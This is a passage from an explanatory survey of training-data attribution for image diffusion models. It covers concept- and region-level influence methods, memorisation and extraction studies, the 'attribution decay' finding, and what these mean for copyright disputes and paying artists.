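| TIDE | 140 hours | under a second | 140 hours |

TIDE's preparation time includes estimating TID's curvature matrices. The timings for AbU+ and its student come from an older type of processor than those for MUCS and TIDE, and the image models also differed, so only the large gaps in the table are meaningful. After about 65 queries, the AbU+ student would have taken less total time than its teacher. TIDE would overtake MUCS after about 18. Either student would need about 3 gigabytes in total to store 768 numbers for each training image.

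Image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, according to *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*. Hours of processor time per query would cost far more, so only the embedding methods are cheap enough to run on every picture a service sells.

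## Can influence be traced for one concept, one region or one step?

A model that draws "a teapot in the style of an engraving" may have learned the shape of teapots mostly from product photographs, and the fine parallel lines from engravings of ships and churches. A single ranking of training images by their influence on the whole picture mixes these two groups, and one group can fill the top places.

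In *Concept-TRAK*, for example, Park, Lai and colleagues (2025) had Stable Diffusion 1.4 draw cats and dogs in graffiti and stained-glass styles, then used DAS to rank 100,000 LAION images. Even when they averaged over 256 pictures per prompt, 92.5% of the images ranked in the top ten showed the style and none showed the animal. Researchers have therefore tried to trace one concept, one region or one part of the denoising process at a time.

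### Concept-TRAK

An influence function combines a gradient for the output with a gradient for each training image. Concept-TRAK changes what it differentiates for the output. From the same noisy latent, the denoiser predicts the noise twice, once with the full prompt and once without the words for the concept. The difference is

d = e(full prompt) − e(prompt without the concept)

This is the same kind of difference that classifier-free guidance exaggerates. The method then computes how the weights would have to move to push the prediction further along d. Apart from a constant, the gradient is

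g(concept) = d · ∇e(full prompt)

D-TRAK has e in place of d, so its gradient reflects everything in the picture.

This example uses two numbers in the latent of the engraved teapot. The model predicts noise of (0.5, 0.9) for the full prompt, (0.1, 0.9) for "in the style of an engraving" and (0.5, 0.2) for "a teapot". Removing the teapot from the prompt gives d = (0.4, 0), and removing the style gives d = (0, 0.7). The example also assumes that the model has two weights, each of which shifts a different one of the two numbers, with the same curvature for both. The gradient, scaled to length 1, is then (1, 0) for the teapot and (0, 1) for the style.

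Suppose a photograph of a teapot has the gradient (0.96, 0.28) and an engraving of a ship has (0.28, 0.96). The photograph then scores 0.96 for the teapot and 0.28 for the style, while the engraving scores 0.28 for the teapot and 0.96 for the style. With D-TRAK's direction for the whole picture, (0.5, 0.9), the photograph scores 0.73 and the engraving 1.00, so the engraving ranks first and nothing indicates that it contributed only the style.

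Concept-TRAK also changes the gradient for the training images. It uses a loss that pulls the model's estimate of the clean picture towards the training image. To get noisy versions of that image, it runs the sampler backwards instead of adding random noise, and it scales the gradient at every step to length 1. Park and colleagues added these changes one by one in a test on 48 pictures, where the method had to find known exemplars among 100,000 other images. Plain TRAK put 4% of the exemplars in the top ten. The concept gradient raised this to 26%, the new training loss to 34%, the reversed sampler to 56% and the scaling to 96%. Much of the gain therefore came from steadier gradients rather than from isolating the concept. This fits Xie and colleagues' finding that long gradients at some noise levels distort the scores.

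The table shows how many of the ten top-ranked images contained the requested animal or style, for single pictures and for averages over 256 pictures.

| Method | Animal, one picture | Style, one picture | Animal, 256 pictures | Style, 256 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-TRAK | 93.4% | 91.9% | 100% | 95.0% |
| DAS | 2.5% | 4.7% | 0% | 92.5% |
| TRAK | 3.4% | 1.3% | 12.5% | 85.0% |

Concept-TRAK did less well on rarer concepts. For single pictures of Pikachu or the Simpsons in the style of Van Gogh or Picasso, 58.1% of its top images contained the right character and 58.1% had the right style. For pictures of jaguars, about 19% of the top images showed jaguars, and the method sometimes returned tigers. The 100,000 images may contain fewer than ten jaguars, in which case no method could score 100%.

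A separate experiment used a small model trained on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles. When the model drew a red triangle, which was not in its training set, 80% of Concept-TRAK's top images for shape were triangles and 90% of those for colour were red. D-TRAK's single ranking for the whole picture contained only blue triangles, so it missed the colour. In a similar experiment in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, with a different denoiser, D-TRAK found the colour almost perfectly and missed the shape. The concept that dominates a whole-picture ranking can therefore change from one model to another.

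These tests check whether the top images contain the concept, not whether they influenced the output. For the results on Stable Diffusion, a vision-language model classified each image as containing the concept or not. A photograph of a teapot would pass whether or not it affected the model, and a search for "teapot" in the captions would probably do well too. Park and colleagues call this a sanity check. They rejected the LDS because a model trained on half of the images can usually still draw a common concept, and because retraining dozens of text-to-image models would take too much computation.

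The exemplar test has a similar weakness. In Wang and colleagues' original version, fine-tuning on the exemplar changed the model's weights. For Concept-TRAK, the researchers froze the weights and trained only the new token's vector. The exemplar therefore had no influence on the weights whose gradients the method compares, yet the method ranked it highly.

### Region-level attribution

A user may want to trace a region of the picture, such as the part showing the teapot, rather than the word "teapot". *Region-Level Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained to do this. It receives the prompt, the generated picture with the chosen region marked, and one training image. It returns a score and a box around the part of the training image that it estimates contributed most to that region.

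To train the detector on examples with known sources, the researchers fine-tuned copies of Stable Diffusion 2.1, each on one object from one photograph. Each copy then generated its object in new scenes, such as a particular bench in a Japanese tea room. The detector first learned to draw the box, then to give the photograph used to fine-tune that copy a score near 1 and photographs used for other copies a score near 0.

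On a dataset with many kinds of object, the detector ranked the correct photograph first in 9.7% of cases and located the object correctly in 72%. CountGD, the object-counting model it was built from, scored 4.9% and 43% without this training. Nguyen and colleagues also show that methods for whole images can match the wrong object. For the bench, one returned a picture of a tree whose leaves resembled those of a tree in the background.

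The detector works only for objects, so it could search for the source of the teapot but not of the engraving style. It doesn't use the generator's weights or gradients. It learns what a fine-tuned object looks like in new scenes, and its training counts every other object of the same kind as a wrong match, so for a particular black cat, all other cats are wrong matches. In ordinary training, a model learns about cats from a great many photographs, so searching for a single source may be the wrong way to trace a cat it generates.

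Nguyen and colleagues argue that fine-tuning changes the generator very little. In 100 pairs of pictures made before and after fine-tuning, the average CLIP similarity was 0.95. The pictures therefore look alike, but they may not depend on the training data in the same way. The detector processes five training images per second on an older graphics processor, so checking a million images for one region would take about 56 hours unless a faster method narrowed them down first.

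### Comparing patches without the model

Zhao and colleagues' method needs the training images but no access to the model. It adds noise to the generated picture, compares the patch around every pixel with every patch in the training set, and weights the training patches using Kamb and Ganguli's formula. For each pixel, it adds up the weights of the 100 closest patches from a given training image. That image's score is the total over all pixels, averaged over five noise levels. The patches are 3 to 21 pixels wide and generally larger at higher noise, and the method also compares them at half resolution.

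The researchers tested this on small models without prompts. The table gives the LDS for generated pictures.

| Method | Cars and horses | CIFAR-10 | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Patch comparison | 0.159 | 0.074 | 0.139 |
| D-TRAK | 0.188 | 0.111 | 0.168 |

They also removed each method's 1,000 top-ranked images and retrained the model. For the cars and horses, the median pixel distance between the old and new pictures was 8.43 with patch comparison, 7.68 with D-TRAK and 6.68 with CLIP similarity. When the change was measured with CLIP instead, D-TRAK's removals had a slightly larger effect. The patch rankings therefore give some information about which training images affect the output, although the method never uses the model.

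Since the score is a sum over pixels, summing only over those inside the teapot would give a score for that region. But this wouldn't separate the teapot from the style. Many patches inside the teapot would contain parallel lines and match engravings of any subject. Smooth colour photographs of teapots would match few of these patches, even if the model had learned the shape from those photographs.

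The method gives the same answer for every model trained on the same data, so it can't detect that one model learned from an image and another did not. Zhao and colleagues describe it as formalising "perceived similarity" rather than "parametric causality". The noisiest levels also provide little information, and Zhao and colleagues found it best to ignore everything above level 500 out of 1,000. Text-to-image models determine much of the layout at high noise, so the method is probably better at tracing texture and local detail than composition.

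### Following one factor through the denoising steps

Journey TRAK gives each training image a separate score at every denoising step. In October 2026, *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* proposed comparing how the model's response to one factor changes from step to step, which it calls a counterfactual response trajectory. The counterfactual is a change to the prompt, not the removal of training data.

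For the teapot, the method would add noise to the generated picture and run the denoiser on it twice, with one word changed. If a stands for the activations of a layer, the response at noise level t is

R(t) = a(xₜ, "a teapot in the style of an engraving") − a(xₜ, "a vase in the style of an engraving")

Both runs use the same noisy picture, so the effects of the style mostly cancel. The method records the strength of the response and the direction in which it changes between noise levels. It does the same for every training image, then ranks the images by how well their trajectories match the picture's. The ranking gives less weight to variation that is common throughout the training set.

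In the test with the missing red triangles, about 92% of the top ten images for shape and 94% of those for colour were correct. The researchers also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 12,500 paintings in five styles and used it to generate pictures of cats and dogs. Of the top ten images for these pictures, 88.7% had the right style, but only 14.7% showed the right animal. The four older methods tested, which did not include Concept-TRAK, reached at most 21.3% for style and 3.0% for animal. These figures come from only 30 pictures.

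The result on animals is probably weak because Stable Diffusion could already draw cats and dogs before the fine-tuning. Most of the images it learned this from would then be in its original training set, so ranking the 12,500 paintings could not find them.

The trajectories can distinguish images that a single score cannot. The researchers chose 12 pairs of butterfly photographs with nearly equal Concept-TRAK scores for the same generated butterfly. In the one pair they examined step by step, the two photographs' scores accumulated at different points in denoising. The median distance between the internal responses to the two photographs in a pair was 0.656, compared with 0.451 for the same photograph with different noise.

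In the test with triangles and circles, noise levels 300 to 100 contributed most to the match for both shape and colour. This means that the responses at those levels best distinguish the training images from one another, not that the model determines shapes that late.

The paper includes two experiments that remove training data. In one, the researchers retrained a model without one of two painting styles. Its denoising error on pictures in the missing style rose more than when they removed the same number of paintings at random, and the rise varied between steps. This shows that training data can affect some steps more than others, but it doesn't test the ranking. In the other, removing the top-ranked paintings changed the retrained models more than random removal did. Neither experiment tests whether removing the images ranked highest for one factor changes that factor in a picture without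 changing the others.

### Could a feature direction be the unit of attribution?

A sparse autoencoder might find a feature for the parallel lines in the engraved teapot. As with the stripes feature earlier, the model did not necessarily learn this feature from the training images that activate it most, because activation measures how the trained model responds to an image.

Activation and influence can differ widely. Suppose that a model's prediction is w · a, where a is the feature's activation and w is a weight. The gradient of half the squared error is then

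(prediction error) · a

An engraving with an activation of 10 and an error of 0.01 has a gradient of 0.1. An unusual woodcut with an activation of 2 and an error of 0.5 has a gradient of 1, so it changes the weight ten times as much at the end of training.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive the connection for language models. If v is a feature direction, they differentiate the activation along v instead of the loss on the output:

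influence of i = ∇(v · a(output)) · H⁻¹gᵢ

They then simplify this in stages, first leaving out the curvature and the way each input's activations depend on the weights. Next, they replace the loss gradient with the difference between the activation for the training text and the activation for the model's own answer. Leaving out the model's own answer as well gives the plain activation, v · a(xᵢ). This score can be high for text the model would have produced anyway, even though training on such text changes the model little.

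They tested these scores by retraining. They fine-tuned a language model on datasets in which half the examples were harmful or wrong, such as bad medical advice, and ranked the examples using a direction for "evil" answers. Removing the top-ranked examples and fine-tuning again made the model's answers less evil. The full formula worked best on all four datasets. The simpler scores often did about as well as ordinary influence functions, and plain activation was 20 times faster. So activation can be a useful guide, at least when fine-tuning introduces new behaviour.

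Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, ran a similar test on image classifiers. They used TRAK to find the training images that mattered most for detecting snakes in a middle layer, then removed up to 10,000 of them and retrained. The concept was as easy to detect as before. The same was true of a second concept, a sharp change from fine to coarse detail. They conclude that the network learns such concepts from many images and doesn't depend on any small group of them. However, after each retraining they fitted a new direction for each concept to the same labelled images, so the test doesn't show whether the direction stayed the same.

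No one appears to have published such a test for a feature direction in a diffusion model. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces attention heads in small language models to training text. It warns that influence scores "do not inherently imply causality" and therefore deletes or duplicates the top-ranked text in new training runs. A researcher could test the engraving feature by retraining an image model without the images that activate the feature most, then comparing it with a model trained without an equal number of other engravings.

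A separate test would be needed to check whether the feature affects the picture. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same features from language models in many contexts and found that few of them had a consistent effect on the output. The feature could also be hard to find again in the retrained model, since even two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn different features.

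## Does any single training image matter in a model trained on very many?

A single training image matters a great deal if the model has memorised it, meaning the model can reproduce it nearly unchanged. Large models memorise a small number of images. For other outputs, the influence of any one image seems to shrink as the training set grows, and removing a whole artist's work can leave a generated picture almost the same.

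### Training images that models reproduce

In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues counted a generated picture as containing copied material if an object or background in it also appeared in a training image, apart from small changes such as mirroring. They first compared models trained on different numbers of face photographs. With 300 photographs, most generated faces were extremely similar to training images. With 3,000, clear copies were infrequent. With 30,000, the generated faces were no closer to the training images than those images were to one another.

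Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied training images even though its training set was far larger. The researchers gave it 9,000 captions from LAION and compared the results with 12 million of its training images, using a network designed to detect copies. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, had a similarity to a training image above 0.5, above which the researchers saw a good deal of copying. Prompts containing the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced one particular sofa about 20% of the time. The 12 million images made up less than 0.6% of the training data, so the true rate of copying was probably higher.

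Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, used a stricter definition, under which the whole picture had to match a training image almost pixel for pixel. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training set, 175 million pictures in total. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a memorised image and compared it with the training set. They did the same with Google's Imagen, and also tried the captions of unusual images, those furthest from their neighbours in CLIP's embedding space.

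| Model | Captions tried | Training images reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 350,000 most duplicated | 94 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10,000 most unusual | 0 |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 |
| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 |

The researchers also inspected the 1,000 most suspicious pictures from Stable Diffusion by eye, which raised its total to 109 near-copies.

Imagen's higher rate for duplicated images partly reflects how they were selected, since its 1,000 captions came from the very top of the list. The three unusual images are more informative because each appeared only once in Imagen's training set, which shows that a model can reproduce an image from a single copy among many millions.

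When a model reproduces a training image, duplication usually plays a large part. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion had at least 100 near-copies in the training set, although their search deliberately favoured such images. In the 12 million images that Somepalli and colleagues searched, a random image had 11.6 copies on average, while the images that Stable Diffusion matched closely had 34.1. They point out that duplicating every image equally would leave the model unchanged if the number of training updates stayed the same, so the effect comes from some images appearing far more often than others.

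Duplicates also make it harder to define "one image". If a poster appears in 100 files, removing one file changes almost nothing, as with the two lighthouse photographs. Researchers have to remove every copy to measure the poster's influence.

Nasr and colleagues also compared models trained with and without a given image. They hid the left half of each of 100 small pictures from CIFAR-10 and had the models fill it in. The best reconstructions were much closer to the original when the models had trained on it. After they removed near-duplicates from CIFAR-10, the number of images they could extract fell from 1,280 to 986, so duplication only partly explained the extraction in that dataset.

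### When memorisation begins

A denoiser that minimised its training loss perfectly would only reproduce its training images, so long enough training should lead to memorisation. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues measured how long this takes in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (2025). They trained U-Nets on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces, and counted a generated face as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

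The models drew good faces after about 100,000 training steps, however many photographs they had. Memorisation began later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph:

start of memorisation ≈ 300 · n

A model trained on 1,000 photographs starts copying them after 300,000 steps, and one trained on 30,000 starts after 9 million. A larger training set therefore leaves a longer period in which the model produces good images without copying. Wider networks started producing good images sooner, and also started copying sooner.

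Larger training sets delayed memorisation in proportion to their size, even when each model had processed every photograph equally often. The researchers kept exposure equal by using all the photographs in every training step. The delay was therefore not just a result of a model seeing each image less often when there are more of them.

*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) independently found the same roughly linear relation. In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) confirmed it on 2,048 to 16,384 images from CIFAR-10 and found that larger models memorise sooner. They consider it largely settled that big models rarely memorise because developers stop training them long before the average image would be at risk of being memorised.

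Heavily duplicated images are an exception to that average. Somepalli and colleagues suspect that Stable Diffusion was trained long enough to overfit a small, much-repeated part of its data. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that most extraction studies rely on captions, access to the training set or other outside information, so they may miss some cases.

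### Removing an image without retraining

A picture can depend on a training image without being a copy of it. Testing for this dependence requires a model trained without the image, and doing this for every image would normally take a separate training run for each. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, avoided this with a diffusion ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained denoisers at every denoising step. To remove an image, they switched off every denoiser trained on it.

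The difficulty is to do this without also removing other images. Dai and Gifford give each image a code of ones and zeros, with one digit per denoiser. A 1 means that the denoiser trains on the image. Every code has the same number of ones, and no two images share a code. With four denoisers and two ones per code, there are six codes:

| Image | Code | Denoisers trained on it | Still active after removing A |
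|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1100 | 1 and 2 | none |
| B | 1010 | 1 and 3 | 3 |
| C | 1001 | 1 and 4 | 4 |
| D | 0110 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| E | 0101 | 2 and 4 | 4 |
| F | 0011 | 3 and 4 | 3 and 4 |

Removing A switches off denoisers 1 and 2. Another image would disappear with it only if both ones in its code were in the first two places, which would make its code the same as A's.

The number of codes grows very quickly with the number of denoisers. An earlier version of the work, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (Dai and Gifford, 2024), used 22 denoisers in most ensembles and trained each on about half the data. There are 705,432 ways to choose 11 denoisers out of 22, more than enough to give each of 162,770 images its own code. A billion images would need only 33 denoisers, though each would have to train on about half a billion images.

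The ensembles generated pictures of about the same quality as those from ordinary diffusion models trained on the same data. Their FID was usually between about half and twice that of the ordinary models. With small training sets, the ensembles' pictures were blurrier.

### The counterfactual radius

For each generated picture y, Dai and Gifford removed every unit of training data in turn and generated again from the same noise and prompt. A unit is a single image, all the images of one person, or all the works of one artist. If yᵢ is the picture without unit i, then

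counterfactual radius = largest distance between y and any yᵢ

Suppose a training set has four units, and removing each one on its own changes the picture by 2, 3, 2 and 40. The radius is the largest of these changes, 40, so one unit matters a lot. If the changes are 2, 3, 2 and 4, the radius is 4, and no single unit is responsible for much of the picture.

The researchers trained 24 ensembles on 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections of digits, clothing, everyday objects, faces and artworks. They measured distance pixel by pixel and in the embedding space of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, where distance reflects differences in what the pictures show. On both measures, the average radius fell as the training set grew, which they call attribution decay.

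The decline roughly followed a power law, in which every tenfold increase in the number of images divides the radius by the same factor. The fit had an R² of 0.85 for pixels and 0.59 for meaning, where 1 is a perfect fit. The number of images therefore predicts the change in pixels fairly well, but much of the variation in meaning has other causes.

The radius fell even though a larger training set usually has more units to remove, and so more chances for one of them to cause a big change. Dai and Gifford also ran several checks, and the radius fell significantly on both measures in all of them.

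| Check | Smallest set | Largest set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models retrained without each image | 256 digits | 1,024 digits |
| Models that follow text prompts | 712 faces | 162,770 faces |
| Models that follow class labels | 256 digits | 8,192 digits |
| Same share of the data removed each time | 256 digits | 8,192 digits |
| Same number of passes through the data | 10,627 faces | 162,770 faces |

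The first check took 1,282 training runs, one with each digit left out and two with all the digits. It is the most direct evidence that the decline is not a by-product of the ensembles, but it covers only very small training sets.

The radius also fell when each unit was a person or an artist. The result for people comes from six ensembles, but the result for artists comes from only two, one trained on 1,336 artworks and the other on 50,000. The two sets of artworks came from different collections, and the smaller set consists of faces from museum art, so the number of artworks may not be the only reason for the difference in radius.

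### Pictures that did not change at all

Retraining or switching off denoisers usually changes some pixels slightly, even if an image has no influence. To look for pictures with a radius of exactly zero, Dai and Gifford trained an ensemble on handwritten digits in pure black and white. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 had a radius of zero, meaning that every pixel stayed the same whichever unit they removed.

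This test was easier than the others. According to the 2024 paper, the units were 190 random groups of about 316 digits, and each of the 20 denoisers trained on about a tenth of the data, so removing a group switched off only two denoisers instead of half of them.

The 14 digits prove that such pictures exist, but they are only 0.4% of the total. Whether outputs are "often" unattributable, as the title states, depends on how small a change must be before one ignores it.

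### Why the most similar image is often the wrong answer

Dai and Gifford also tested the common practice of tracing a picture to the training image it most resembles. They removed that image's unit and generated the picture again. If the new picture still most resembled the removed image, the likeness evidently didn't depend on it.

Some attributions change by chance, so they also removed random units for comparison. If p₁ is the share of attributions that stay the same after removing the nearest unit, and p₂ the share that stay the same after removing a random one, then

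false attribution rate = p₁/p₂

If 60% stay the same in the first case and 80% in the second, the rate is 0.6/0.8, or 75%. The rate rose with the size of the training set, and it did so at almost every step in two long series of ensembles trained on digits and clothing.

In the model trained on 1,336 artworks, one generated picture was closest to *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden. Removing all of Campin's works changed the picture considerably. In the model trained on 50,000, another picture was closest to a view of Castel Gandolfo by the 18th-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's works changed that picture very little.

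The false attribution rate can overstate how often attributions are wrong. A picture might change noticeably when the nearest training image is missing and still resemble that image more than any other. The test would count the attribution as false, even though the image had some influence.

### Does averaging hide the influence of single images?

An ensemble may be less sensitive to a single image than an ordinary model. Suppose a denoiser trained on an unusual emblem predicts 1 for some pixel, and a denoiser trained without it predicts 0. In an ordinary model, removing the emblem from the training data changes the prediction from 1 to 0. In an ensemble where half the denoisers trained on the emblem, removing it changes the average prediction only from 0.5 to 0.

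Averaging could also prevent an ensemble from reproducing a memorised image, because half the denoisers would pull the picture towards something else. But averaging halves the effect in this example whatever the size of the training set, so it can't by itself explain why the radius falls. The retrained models, which involved no averaging, also showed a decline, so the downward trend is better established than the exact size of the radius.

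Switching off half the denoisers can also change a picture for reasons unrelated to the missing image. Denoisers trained on little data disagree more, so removing any half of them changes the picture. A large radius is therefore weak evidence that one image was responsible, though a small radius is good evidence that no single image was responsible in that ensemble.

The removal was not always complete. In the 2024 version, most of the ensembles for faces and artworks used Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, whose training data may have included some of the same images. Dai and Gifford trained a separate autoencoder for some of the face models to avoid this.

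### From 162,770 images to a billion

Commercial models train on up to about a billion images, some 6,000 times as many as the largest set in these experiments. The 2024 paper extends the fitted line to 100 million images and predicts a radius of about 7 for a 256 × 256 pixel picture. If colour values run from 0 to 1, each value would typically change by 0.016, which would be very hard to see.

The prediction assumes that a billion varied images behave like a larger version of these collections. The largest collection contains only photographs of celebrities' faces, so almost any feature of one face appears in many others. A web collection also gains new subjects as it grows, so it might contain a billion images but only one photograph of a striped lighthouse, and that photograph could still matter.

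To explain their result, Dai and Gifford conjecture that the features a model needs are spread over many training images, so the others can make up for any one that is missing. If so, a single image should keep its influence when few others share its features. Removing duplicates, which usually reduces memorisation, might then also make outputs easier to trace.

Dai and Gifford acknowledge that a model trained on vast amounts of data can still produce a traceable picture, and cite the memorised images as examples. We can infer little about these rare cases from a low average radius. A low average is also a weak guarantee of privacy, although they describe attribution decay as a natural form of privacy protection. In 58% of the images extracted from Stable Diffusion, the main subject was a recognisable person.

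An image can also leave a trace in a model without affecting the model's usual outputs. With models trained on half of CIFAR-10, Nasr and colleagues identified 71% of the training images from the models' loss on them, while wrongly flagging only 1% of other images.

### Groups of images can still matter

Dai and Gifford removed one unit at a time, so they could not detect influence that several units share, such as the works of two painters of harbour scenes. In the check with a fixed share of the data, each removal took out one of 96 random groups. Every kind of digit remained in the other 95, so the check did not test the effect of removing a whole kind, such as all the sevens.

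The paper states that its findings don't rule out attribution to larger groups of images. It also uses this to explain why other attribution methods do well in tests, which usually remove many influential images together. Methods such as GUDA, which estimates the effect of a whole style or category, are therefore compatible with attribution decay. It is still unknown how large a group has to be before its influence stops shrinking. The entire training set is always large enough, but attributing every picture to all of it would be uninformative.

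### What the press made of it

Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* said that the study made such proof "impossible", and that even an output that looked exactly like an artist's work would be the same if that work had not been in the training data. The second claim is wrong for memorised images. The first has some basis in the paper, which calls attribution "practically impossible" for current diffusion models, but uses the term to mean attribution to a single unit of data.

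Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gave the example of a model that might still produce something like a Picasso after all of Picasso's work was removed from its training data. Dai and Gifford used prompts for faces and measured how much a given picture changed, so they did not test whether a model could still imitate a named artist.

If a model did pass such a test, it would probably be because other files still contained information about the artist. Dai told Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, that parodies and glimpses of David Hockney's *A Bigger Splash* might be enough for a model to draw something similar. Paul Melcher, who has long worked in image licensing, argues in Kaptur's *can ai images be traced back to their sources* that removing one file does not remove a work that survives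 in reproductions and descriptions.

### Copyright disputes

Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access", one of the elements used to establish copyright infringement. On this view, if a picture would have come out the same without a certain work, the model didn't need access to that work to make it. But access normally means that the alleged copier had an opportunity to see the work, and a company that trained on it had that opportunity. A court might therefore find access even if the work had no effect on the picture.

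James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, draws a more cautious conclusion in MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026). With reliable attribution, a court could determine whether a likeness was due to copying or coincidence. The study suggests that attribution will fail for the models people care about, so he expects courts and technologists to need other ways of assessing copying.

Gifford argues in the same article that companies should change their models to be able to show that outputs are not derived from particular people or works. A company using an ensemble could keep generating pictures until one had a small enough radius. This would not work for Stable Diffusion or DALL·E in their current form, because their developers did not build them from parts that can be switched off. Even if the radius for single works were small, the picture could still depend on a group of them.

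Yavuz notes that a company could be liable for training a model even if no one could trace a particular output to the training images. The company has to copy the images to train the model, whatever the model later draws. Dai told Yavuz it was ironic that, if one regards training on people's work as infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is".

Some legal arguments don't depend on tracing outputs to training images. Melcher points to one, the claim that generated works flood the market and lower the value of human ones. Two US judges disagreed about this claim in June 2025, in cases about language models. Judge Alsup rejected it in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Chhabria wrote that it would often determine whether training counts as fair use, but he ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had not presented evidence for it.

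### Paying artists

Attribution decay is a serious problem for any scheme that pays artists according to their leave-one-out influence. Suppose a model trains on the work of 1,000 painters, and removing any one painter's work changes nothing. Each painter would receive nothing, although the model could not produce paintings without their combined work. Dai makes a similar point about a lawsuit, noting that the model would not exist if every artist withdrew their work.

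A scheme could instead use Shapley values to divide the painters' joint effect among them, pay groups such as the painters of one style, or pay a flat fee for every image used in training. The flat fee would require only a reliable list of the training images, and no one would have to trace an output. Melcher argues that, before training, companies should record which images they will use and what they licensed.
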